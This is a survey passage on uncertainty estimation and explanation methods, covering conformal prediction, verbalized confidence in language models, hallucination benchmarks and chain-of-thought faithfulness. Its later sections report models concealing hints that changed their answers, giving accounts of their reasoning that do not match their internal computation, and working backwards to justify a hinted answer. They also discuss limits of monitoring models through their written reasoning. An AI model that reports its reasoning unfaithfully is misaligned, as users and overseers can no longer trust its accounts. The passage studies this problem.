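A developer who knows the groups can run the procedure separately in each if each has enough labelled cases. The score 1 − p gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this problem by scoring each case by the total probability of all the answers ranked at or above the correct one.

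### When the data shift

The argument about ranks fails if new cases come from a different source than the calibration cases, the labelled cases used to set q. Probabilities can also become less reliable when the source changes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration worsened as the data shifted.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on data from 400 patients at an Indian hospital, then applied them to 97 patients in Boston. With recalibration where it helped, the models' expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.022 on the Indian test patients. In Boston it was 0.68 to 0.76, and the prediction sets' coverage fell to 21–25%, against a target of 90%.

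This was an unusually harsh test. Kidney disease affected 62.5% of the Indian patients but only 23.7% of the Boston patients, and the Boston data lacked seven of the 24 features, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian patients. The logistic regression model's prediction sets each contained one answer, which was correct for 23.7% of the Boston patients, exactly the share it would get right by answering "kidney disease" for everybody. A doctor who saw only these one-answer sets would have taken them for confident predictions.

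The same model had covered only 80% of the Indian test patients. Chance is a likelier reason than the model's poor calibration, which is Eniolade's explanation. The study used only 60 patients to set q and 61 to test it, and the conformal guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

A shift in the data can reduce coverage much more for some models than for others. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight prediction tasks on one company's supply-chain records from before February 2020, and used records from the next six months to build the prediction sets. On later records, coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results hardly correlated with the size of the fall in coverage.

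A feature report did better. For each model, Lee calculated the top feature's share of total SHAP importance. Of the five models in which it exceeded 40%, three lost more than 70 points of coverage, one lost 18.5 and one lost 0.1. The three models with smaller shares lost 8.5 to 11.3 points. A model that depends mostly on one feature is vulnerable if that feature's values change, as they do for transaction numbers, which are new in every period. The correlation between the share and the loss of coverage was 0.83 for these models, which are gradient-boosted trees, but only 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks. The share is therefore a reasonable warning sign for boosted trees, but two of the five warnings would have overstated the loss.

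Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate on unlabelled data from the new source, using the model's own predictions as labels. This recovers some of the lost coverage but makes the prediction sets larger and therefore less informative.

### Confidence from similar training cases

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) combines conformal prediction with a search for similar cases. The method, DkNN, changes how an ordinary trained network makes predictions. For a new input, it finds the 75 training examples with the most similar internal representations at each layer of the network. For each candidate label j, it then counts the neighbours, across all layers, whose label is not j. A low count means the training data support j.

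To judge whether a count is low, DkNN compares it with the counts for the correct labels of held-out cases:

pⱼ = share of held-out cases whose count is at least as high as the count for j

The prediction is the label with the highest p. DkNN reports two numbers with it:

confidence = 1 − (second-highest p)

credibility = highest p

Confidence is high when the training data support no other label. Credibility is high when they support the predicted one. Suppose a network that reads handwritten digits receives two images:

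| Image | p for "7" | p for "1" | Prediction | Confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 7 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| A letter of the alphabet | 0.02 | 0 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

All the other digits have a p of 0, so the letter gets the higher confidence. Its low credibility shows that "7" does not fit it either. A softmax must divide 100% among the ten digits, so its output cannot show that none of them fits.

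In Papernot and McDaniel's tests, DkNN was about as accurate as the original network (99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits). When they tested the digit reader on pictures of letters, DkNN's average credibility was 6%, while the original network's average softmax probability was 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 9% and 31%.

These figures make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because the two numbers have different scales. For familiar inputs, the p-value of the correct label is spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so a credibility of 40% is ordinary and does not mean a 40% chance of being right. Papernot and McDaniel observe this spread and concede that the softmax at first appears better calibrated on ordinary test images. Credibility is best read as a test of whether the training data are relevant to the input.

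The neighbours also serve as a data report. They explain DkNN's own output, because DkNN computes its prediction and both numbers from their labels. For the original network, they show only which images it represents similarly. Papernot and McDaniel used them in this second way to study a network that had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images with that label showed seven Black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. Earlier researchers had used the photograph to show that the network was biased by skin colour, but the neighbours suggested that the ball also mattered. Cropping out the ball tested this idea and supported it, as the label changed to "racket".

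### Explanations that guarantee a minimum confidence

A feature explanation can also guarantee a minimum confidence. The sets of features that Marques-Silva and Huang favour guarantee the predicted class whatever values the other features take, but not the model's confidence. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) describe a small model that identifies irises from their measurements. For one flower, a petal width of 1.9 is enough to guarantee the label "setosa", but the model's confidence in that label is either 99.3% or 95.3%, depending on the petal length. The explanation therefore guarantees a confidence of 95.3%, the lowest value that the other features allow.

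Chagas and colleagues let the user set this minimum. Their algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. For each attempt, a solver finds the lowest confidence that any values of the dropped features could produce. If that confidence is above the minimum, the feature stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. No feature in the final explanation can be removed without breaking the guarantee.

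They tested the method on boosted trees for four datasets, explaining 100 inputs from each class. The strictest setting required every input that fits the explanation to keep at least 75% of the original input's raw score. For the inputs that the models put in the positive class, the averages were:

| Dataset | Features | Model's confidence | Ordinary explanation: guarantee, length | Strictest setting: guarantee, length |
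|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10 | 0.84 | 0.59, 3.5 features | 0.81, 5.3 features |
| Adult | 14 | 0.87 | 0.58, 4.9 features | 0.84, 6.7 features |
| Mushroom | 22 | 0.99 | 0.62, 3.3 features | 0.99, 8.0 features |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.92 | 0.52, 13.3 features | 0.89, 19.1 features |

The ordinary explanations guarantee little more than the 0.5 needed to keep the class. Chagas and colleagues call the extra length modest, which is fair relative to the total number of features, but the Mushroom explanations more than doubled in length. For between 1% and 34% of inputs, depending on the dataset and class, the algorithm found an explanation with a stronger guarantee and the same length as the ordinary one.

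The guarantee applies to the model's output probability, so a guaranteed 0.89 reflects the model's chance of being right only to the extent that the model is calibrated. The guaranteed value may also be too low, because the solver can choose combinations of feature values that no real email or mushroom has.

### Uncertainty about the attribution itself

LIME and KernelSHAP estimate attributions from a random sample of altered inputs, so the attributions have an uncertainty of their own. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, calculate it with versions called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Both treat the model's score for an altered copy z as a linear explanation plus an error:

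f(z) = φ · z + error, where the error has variance σ² / π(z)

φ is the attribution, and π(z) is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives the copy. Standard Bayesian formulas then give a 95% credible interval for each feature, a range that should contain its attribution with 95% probability. For one person in a dataset about reoffending, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies they narrowed, and being female clearly ranked first.

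The same formulas estimate how many more copies a user needs for an interval of a given width. For images of the digit 4, the number ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision required, so a fixed default will be too large for some inputs and too small for others.

Slack and colleagues checked how often 95% intervals based on 100 copies contained the true attribution. Depending on the data, 91.4% to 97.2% of BayesLIME's intervals did, and 87.9% to 98.4% of BayesSHAP's. But the "true" attribution was the output of the same method with 10,000 copies, so this tests the sampling error and not the faithfulness of the method. In the loan example, more copies would narrow the interval for the missed payment towards 45 with equal weights and towards 40 with KernelSHAP's weights, until each interval excluded the other method's answer.

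The error term is more informative about faithfulness. With unlimited copies, the uncertainty about φ shrinks to zero, but the error term still measures how badly a linear explanation fits the model around the input. Slack and colleagues tested whether using it to select explanations gives better ones. They hid the parts of handwritten digits that an explanation ranked as most important and asked 31 people to name the digit. People were wrong 30.7% of the time when the explanation was selected using BayesLIME's error measure, and 25.7% of the time when it was selected using LIME's usual measure of fit. The parts hidden using BayesLIME's measure were therefore somewhat more important to human readers, which is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness to the network.

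## Confidence that language models state in words

A language model can also state its confidence in its text, as a number ("80%") or a hedge ("I think"). This is called verbalized confidence, and it is usually the only kind that chatbot users see, because the interface does not show them the model's token probabilities. The model writes "80%" token by token, like the rest of its answer, so nothing in its architecture makes the number match the probability that the answer is right or the probability that the model would have given a different answer.

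### Accuracy and internal confidence

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and a tester then asks it each question many more times. On 60 questions the model always repeats its answer, and 42 of those answers are right. On the other 40, half of the new responses contradict the original answer, and 20 of the original answers are right. The model's internal confidence, estimated by repeated sampling, is therefore 100% for the first group and 50% for the second. Here are two ways it might state its confidence:

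| Stated confidence | Average gap from accuracy | Average gap from internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 62% for every answer | 0 | 0.28 |
| 100% for the first group, 50% for the second | 0.18 | 0 |

The first policy is perfectly calibrated, because 62 of the 100 answers are right, but it hides the difference between the two groups. The second describes the model exactly but overstates the reliability of the answers the model always repeats, 30% of which are wrong. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs stated confidence that matches accuracy.

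Researchers estimate a model's internal confidence in three main ways. The method that takes the least computation is to average the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. This average can be low just because the answer can be worded in several ways, since "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different tokens for the same answer. Sampling the model repeatedly and comparing the meanings of its responses avoids this problem, but it requires generating many extra responses. The third method uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Researchers usually train a probe on answers already marked right or wrong, so it estimates how likely an answer is to be correct rather than how consistently the model gives it.

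These estimates can disagree. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model whose sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong answer, although its activations resembled those of an uncertain state. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the same 99 trivia questions, then answered each one three more times. DeepSeek made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra answers, while Sonnet made eight and repeated two.

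### Measuring faithful calibration

Faithful calibration is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed measuring it by comparing internal confidence with decisiveness, which is how certain the wording sounds. For a response with L sentences, the score is

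F = 1 − (1/L) Σ | decisiveness of sentence l − internal confidence in sentence l |

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She moved to Paris in 1889." Neither sentence has a hedge, so both have a decisiveness of 1. If none of 10 new responses contradicts the first sentence and 4 contradict the second, the internal confidences are 1 and 0.6. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.4, so F = 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. If the second sentence began with "I think", and readers took that to mean about 60% confidence, F would be about 1, even though the date is wrong (Curie moved in 1891).

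A simple average of these scores is misleadingly high for models that are usually consistent. Suppose a model never hedges, and its internal confidence is 1 for 90 sentences and 0.2 for 10. Its average score is 0.92, although its wording doesn't change when its internal confidence is low. Researchers therefore average the scores within each level of internal confidence, and then average across the levels. With two levels, this model gets (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6.

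With the ten levels that Liu and Cohan use, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. A model that made every sentence sound 50% certain would score 0.75 without distinguishing any sentence from another, because its expressed confidence would be a quarter of a point from its internal confidence on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) is therefore too generous to the measure when it treats 0.5 as the score for any constant or random level of expressed confidence.

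### Whether hedging words have stable meanings

The measure assumes that models use each phrase to express the same level of confidence as people do. But a model might use "perhaps" only when it is nearly certain, and a reader who had learned this could still interpret it correctly. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase. They then tested how well these averages predicted the model's internal confidence in new sentences.

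The typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 when each phrase's average confidence came from the same dataset, and it rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 when the average came from a different one. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who learned what its hedges mean on one kind of question would misjudge them on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across datasets, but its phrases all had nearly the same average confidence, which makes them easy to predict but uninformative.

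Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets. Much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether a sentence is hedged is therefore more informative than which hedge it uses.

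### Stated numbers against internal signals

Numbers are less vague than words, but they can still be wrong. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events, which ends each forecast with a probability. They trained probes on the activations of this model and two general models to predict whether a forecast would prove right. For both the stated probabilities and the probes' predictions, they measured the expected calibration error (ECE) and a ranking score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

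| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | Ranking, probe | Ranking, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

When the forecaster stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Its stated numbers were on the wrong scale, but they ranked right forecasts above wrong ones as well as the probe did. The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned its scale from thousands of marked forecasts while the stated numbers were left uncorrected.

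This advantage disappeared in a further test on maths problems, where Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the numbers from a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The recalibrated numbers had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe still ranked answers better than any alternative they tried. This lead is less certain for GLM-4.7-Flash, where it was not statistically significant after they excluded responses whose reasoning had already given away the answer.

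The forecaster's stated confidence also did not track how consistent its answers were. Sarfati and colleagues had it answer 296 questions ten times at each of several temperatures, which set how randomly it chose tokens. As the temperature rose, the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while stated confidence stayed near 50% and accuracy near 37%. Because the testers caused the inconsistency by raising the temperature, the result does not show how the model treats questions it finds hard. In a larger version of the forecaster, stated confidence was almost the same whether or not the model reasoned before answering, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

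In small models that process both images and text, the gap can be wider. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave two such models 100 photographs of food with four possible labels each, then degraded the photographs in 18 ways. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence between 87% and 90% in every condition. Some of its ranking scores were:

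| Photographs | Wrong answers | Ranking, stated | Ranking, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Heavy compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Heavy motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Heavy glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probabilities generally detected errors much better than the stated numbers. However, most of the scores are based on a handful of errors, and the score for undamaged photographs is based on only one. Both signals failed in the only condition with many errors, where accuracy fell to 22% but token probabilities fell by only 0.057 on average. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable number in only one of five pilot attempts. Ferdous used a single prompt for each model and acknowledges that Qwen2-VL's nearly constant stated confidence of 90% may be partly due to its prompt.

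The results for larger models are better. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence that DeepSeek and Sonnet stated with their answers had ranking scores of 0.956 and 0.937, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among the extra answers. Agreement among three answers can take only four values, so it ranks answers coarsely, and the two models made only 17 errors in total. Still, these results show that stated confidence is not always worse than internal signals.

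Meyer and colleagues also found that stated confidence depends on how the prompt asks for it. They kept each answer fixed and asked for the model's confidence again, once in different words and once as the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 80%. A system that displays only answers above such a threshold would show or hide these answers depending only on the prompt.

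Mistakes in the answer key can make a model look overconfident, because a confident right answer that is marked wrong counts as a confident error. The automatic scoring had marked seven right answers wrong.

### Prompting and training

Some methods try to make a model's wording match its internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) changes only the prompt, adding instructions that encourage the model to reflect on its own uncertainty. It improved faithful calibration by up to 61%, and people preferred its responses to those from a basic prompt in 83% of comparisons, excluding ties. The preference figure measures plausibility and helpfulness rather than faithfulness.

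In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sample a model's answers to a question, add hedges that reflect how far the samples agree, and fine-tune the model on the result. This requires no answer key and leaves the distribution of the model's answers unchanged. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, training teaches it to state that answer without a hedge.

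*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* adjusts the wording after the model has answered, using a list of hedging phrases. The result can be only as good as the confidence estimate supplied, and the most reliable estimate tested requires repeated sampling. All these methods were developed mainly for short answers. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the measurement to long reasoning traces, which earlier methods could not handle.

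Other methods train a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examine reinforcement learning with the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The average penalty is lowest when the model states its actual chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 60%, but 0.36 if it states 95%.

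Reinforcement learning has difficulty teaching models to state low confidence because it can reward only what they already try. Before this training, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, so they rarely received a reward for a low number. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states that value. In one run, calibration improved, but the model got no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. When the trained model was given a harder set of maths problems after an easier one, its accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

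Their remedy, CalibSFT, first fine-tunes the model on a wide range of confidence values. For each question, it samples 50 responses and gives each one the target

c* = ½ (share of the 50 that are right) + ½ z

If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6, the fraction that are right. CalibSFT then picks equal numbers of responses for each target value, since otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. It trains the model to copy the reasoning only from right responses, but the confidence from both right and wrong ones.

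With this step before the reinforcement learning above, the ECE fell from 14.5% to 8.6% on maths and from 31.2% to 18.2% on general reasoning. All the training data were maths problems, so the 18.2% is the error that remains outside the training subject. Wang and colleagues also tried CalibSFT with four other reinforcement learning methods, and the error on general reasoning was 17% to 19% with each.

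### Guessing or declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Tests that count only right answers discourage this, because a guess may be right and a wrong answer scores the same as declining. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025 to penalise wrong answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining counts as zero.

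The test also has a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This is how often the model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly, so it is not the share of all its answers that are wrong. The two can differ greatly, as the results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October 2026, show. The percentages below follow from its published scores and are approximate:

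| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. The two models are roughly equal if a wrong answer does about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

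Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A year earlier, the leading model on the test, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rate of 88%. OpenAI's models have also improved but still guess often. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that their rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly and does not penalise wrong guesses. The rates of 88%, 92% and 51% are not strictly comparable with the 4% because they predate version 1.1 of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy.

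A low hallucination rate does not show that a model declined the right questions, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The net score corrects for this, but it counts one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A doctor checking a drug dose may want a much higher threshold. A model that declines applies a threshold for the user, but if it gave a calibrated confidence with every answer, the doctor could choose their own threshold.

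## Reasons and sources that language models report for their own answers

A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it answered as it did. The most common kind is a chain of thought, the reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, put these steps in a separate "thinking" text that users may never see. Like a stated confidence, these reasons may not match what produced the answer. The model can give reasons that did not affect the answer and leave out ones that did.

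### Planting a cue

The basic experiment checks whether an explanation leaves out something that affected the answer:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the option that the cue favours.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue.

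The cue is the only difference between the two prompts, so it very probably caused the change in the answer. An explanation that doesn't mention the cue leaves out a cause of the answer, even if its other reasons are sensible.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test that Miles Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. They reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on a new question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever option the model had chosen. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a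 hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

These rates vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than size did. Models acknowledged hints about their own previous answer least often (35.5%), followed by hints about a professor's opinion (53.9%).

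The rates also depend on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a difference of a few points between two studies means little.

Users who see only the final answer usually learn less than someone who reads the thinking text. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint, such as "professor", in 10,506 responses that matched a misleading hint:

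| Where the words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |

The thinking-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 final answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained any of the words.

Searching for keywords is a crude method. One keyword for hints in a question's metadata was "source", which could easily appear in a long thinking text for another reason. Young also counted every response that matched the hint instead of the correct answer, so some of those responses may be errors the model would have made without the hint.

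Cue experiments are also limited to detecting reliance on the planted cue, and only when that cue still influences the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models are less easily swayed by such cues, so the experiments yield fewer cases to study.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can also compare an explanation with the model's internal computation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their account, published on the research website Transformer Circuits Thread, describes two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, with internal features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activating a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Combining the two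 paths gives 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. Claude's account is partly right, because one path does combine the 6 and the 9, but the other estimates the whole sum instead of carrying a 1.

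The researchers also changed the features to check that they affect the output. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the year in a journal citation. The year was 1995, the sum of the volume number, 36, and the year before the journal's founding, 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

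Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason why Claude's explanations of arithmetic don't match how it does the sums internally. Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had no such guide for doing the sums internally and developed its own methods.

Claude's explanations of its own answers were faithful in some cases but not in others. When it solved a problem that required the square root of 0.64, researchers found internal features for the intermediate step it described, computing the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, they found no evidence of the calculation Claude claimed to have done. Given a hint that the final answer was 4, Claude worked backwards and supplied an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce that answer.

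These examples show that a model's account of its reasoning can differ from its actual computation, but not how often this happens. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and some of what it finds may come from the method itself. A person needs a few hours to understand the traced computation for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

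Barez and colleagues conclude from such cases that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer without further checks. They set four conditions for a faithful one:

- Causal relevance means that each step matters. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence means that the answer results from the reasoning and not from something else, such as a hint.
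- Completeness means that the reasoning discloses every critical cause of the answer.
- Soundness means that the steps follow the standards of correct reasoning, such as logic.

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 fails the completeness condition. A chain of thought can also fail several conditions and still reach the right answer. In one example, a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then adds up the sides using the correct length, 13, without mentioning the correction. Following the written steps would not give the model's answer.

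Completeness requires a chain of thought to describe only the causally important parts of the model's internal computation, since describing all of it would be impossible. Soundness fits less well with the other conditions, because a model that reasons badly and describes that reasoning accurately is faithful in the usual sense. Barez and colleagues accept that soundness is not strictly required, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary.

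Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety claim depended on the chain of thought being an accurate account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. Barez and colleagues recommend using chains of thought to communicate with people and monitor models, but want researchers to test faithfulness separately and report the results.

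### Wrong steps on easy and hard tasks

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) in effect tests whether a step in a model's reasoning is causally relevant to its answer. Jia and Mu took a question that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. For a maths problem they might change a 2 to a 7, and for other questions they might insert a confident statement of a wrong answer. If the model still reaches the right answer, the altered step did not determine it.

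For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the results on three sets of questions were:

| Questions | Model's ordinary accuracy | Wrong answers after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The written steps therefore mattered more on tasks that the model found harder. The type of alteration does not seem to explain this difference. Only 6.5% of answers were wrong when Jia and Mu inserted the verbal alterations into school maths, compared with 64.5% when they changed numbers in hard arithmetic problems. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 followed altered steps less often overall, and task difficulty had less effect on how often it did so.

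Some of the wrong answers may be ordinary mistakes. Two human annotators judged that the model had ignored the altered step in 40% of one group of wrong answers to the hard reasoning questions. The study also covers only small models, and the hard questions might be easy for a stronger model.

Jia and Mu tested whether the written steps affect the answer, not whether they describe the model's internal computation. They also see a problem with monitoring models by reading their reasoning. On easy tasks, the steps reveal little about what produced the answer. On hard tasks, the steps affect the answer, but an error may reach the answer before the monitor can step in.

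The choice of cases can change the results too. Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, which leaves out many of the hardest ones. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, calculate the effect of such a restriction exactly:

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Faithfulness can be measured by changing a model's reasoning and checking whether its answer changes as it should. On 1,000 arithmetic tasks, counting only the cases where the original answer was right raised the measured faithfulness of GLM-5.3 by 7.4 points compared with counting all cases. It also raised the scores of the three other models. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case when possible, which requires knowing how the answer should change even when the original was wrong. That is easy to calculate for arithmetic but not for most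 questions in ordinary language.

### Predicting the model on related inputs

Mayne and colleagues test explanations by their simulatability, the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The test doesn't require tricking the model or altering its reasoning. Suppose a model judges that a 45-year-old patient has no heart disease and explains that the patient is young. If the explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict the model's answer for an otherwise identical patient aged 65.

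The observer in the experiment is another language model, the predictor. It receives the original question, the answer and a counterfactual input, and predicts the answer to the counterfactual input, once without the explanation and once with it. The result is the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. A gain of 100% means the explanations make every prediction right, and a negative gain means they mislead on average.

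Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Except for the moral dilemmas, they took the counterfactual inputs from real datasets and allowed at most two features to differ. This avoids impossible records, a problem in many tests of feature attribution. Averaged over five predictors, explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy in absolute terms.

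Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to a wrong prediction. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 7% for leading models. One case was a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

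Some of the remaining error comes from randomness, because a model that answers inconsistently cannot be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by sampling two models' answers many times. An observer who always predicted the most common answer would have reached a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The gain from the explanations was only 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

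An explanation can be helpful without containing any knowledge of the model's inner workings. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points; for the GPT-5 family, they fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from models with no access to the one being explained still gave about nine tenths of the gain, probably because different models often use similar criteria for the same question.

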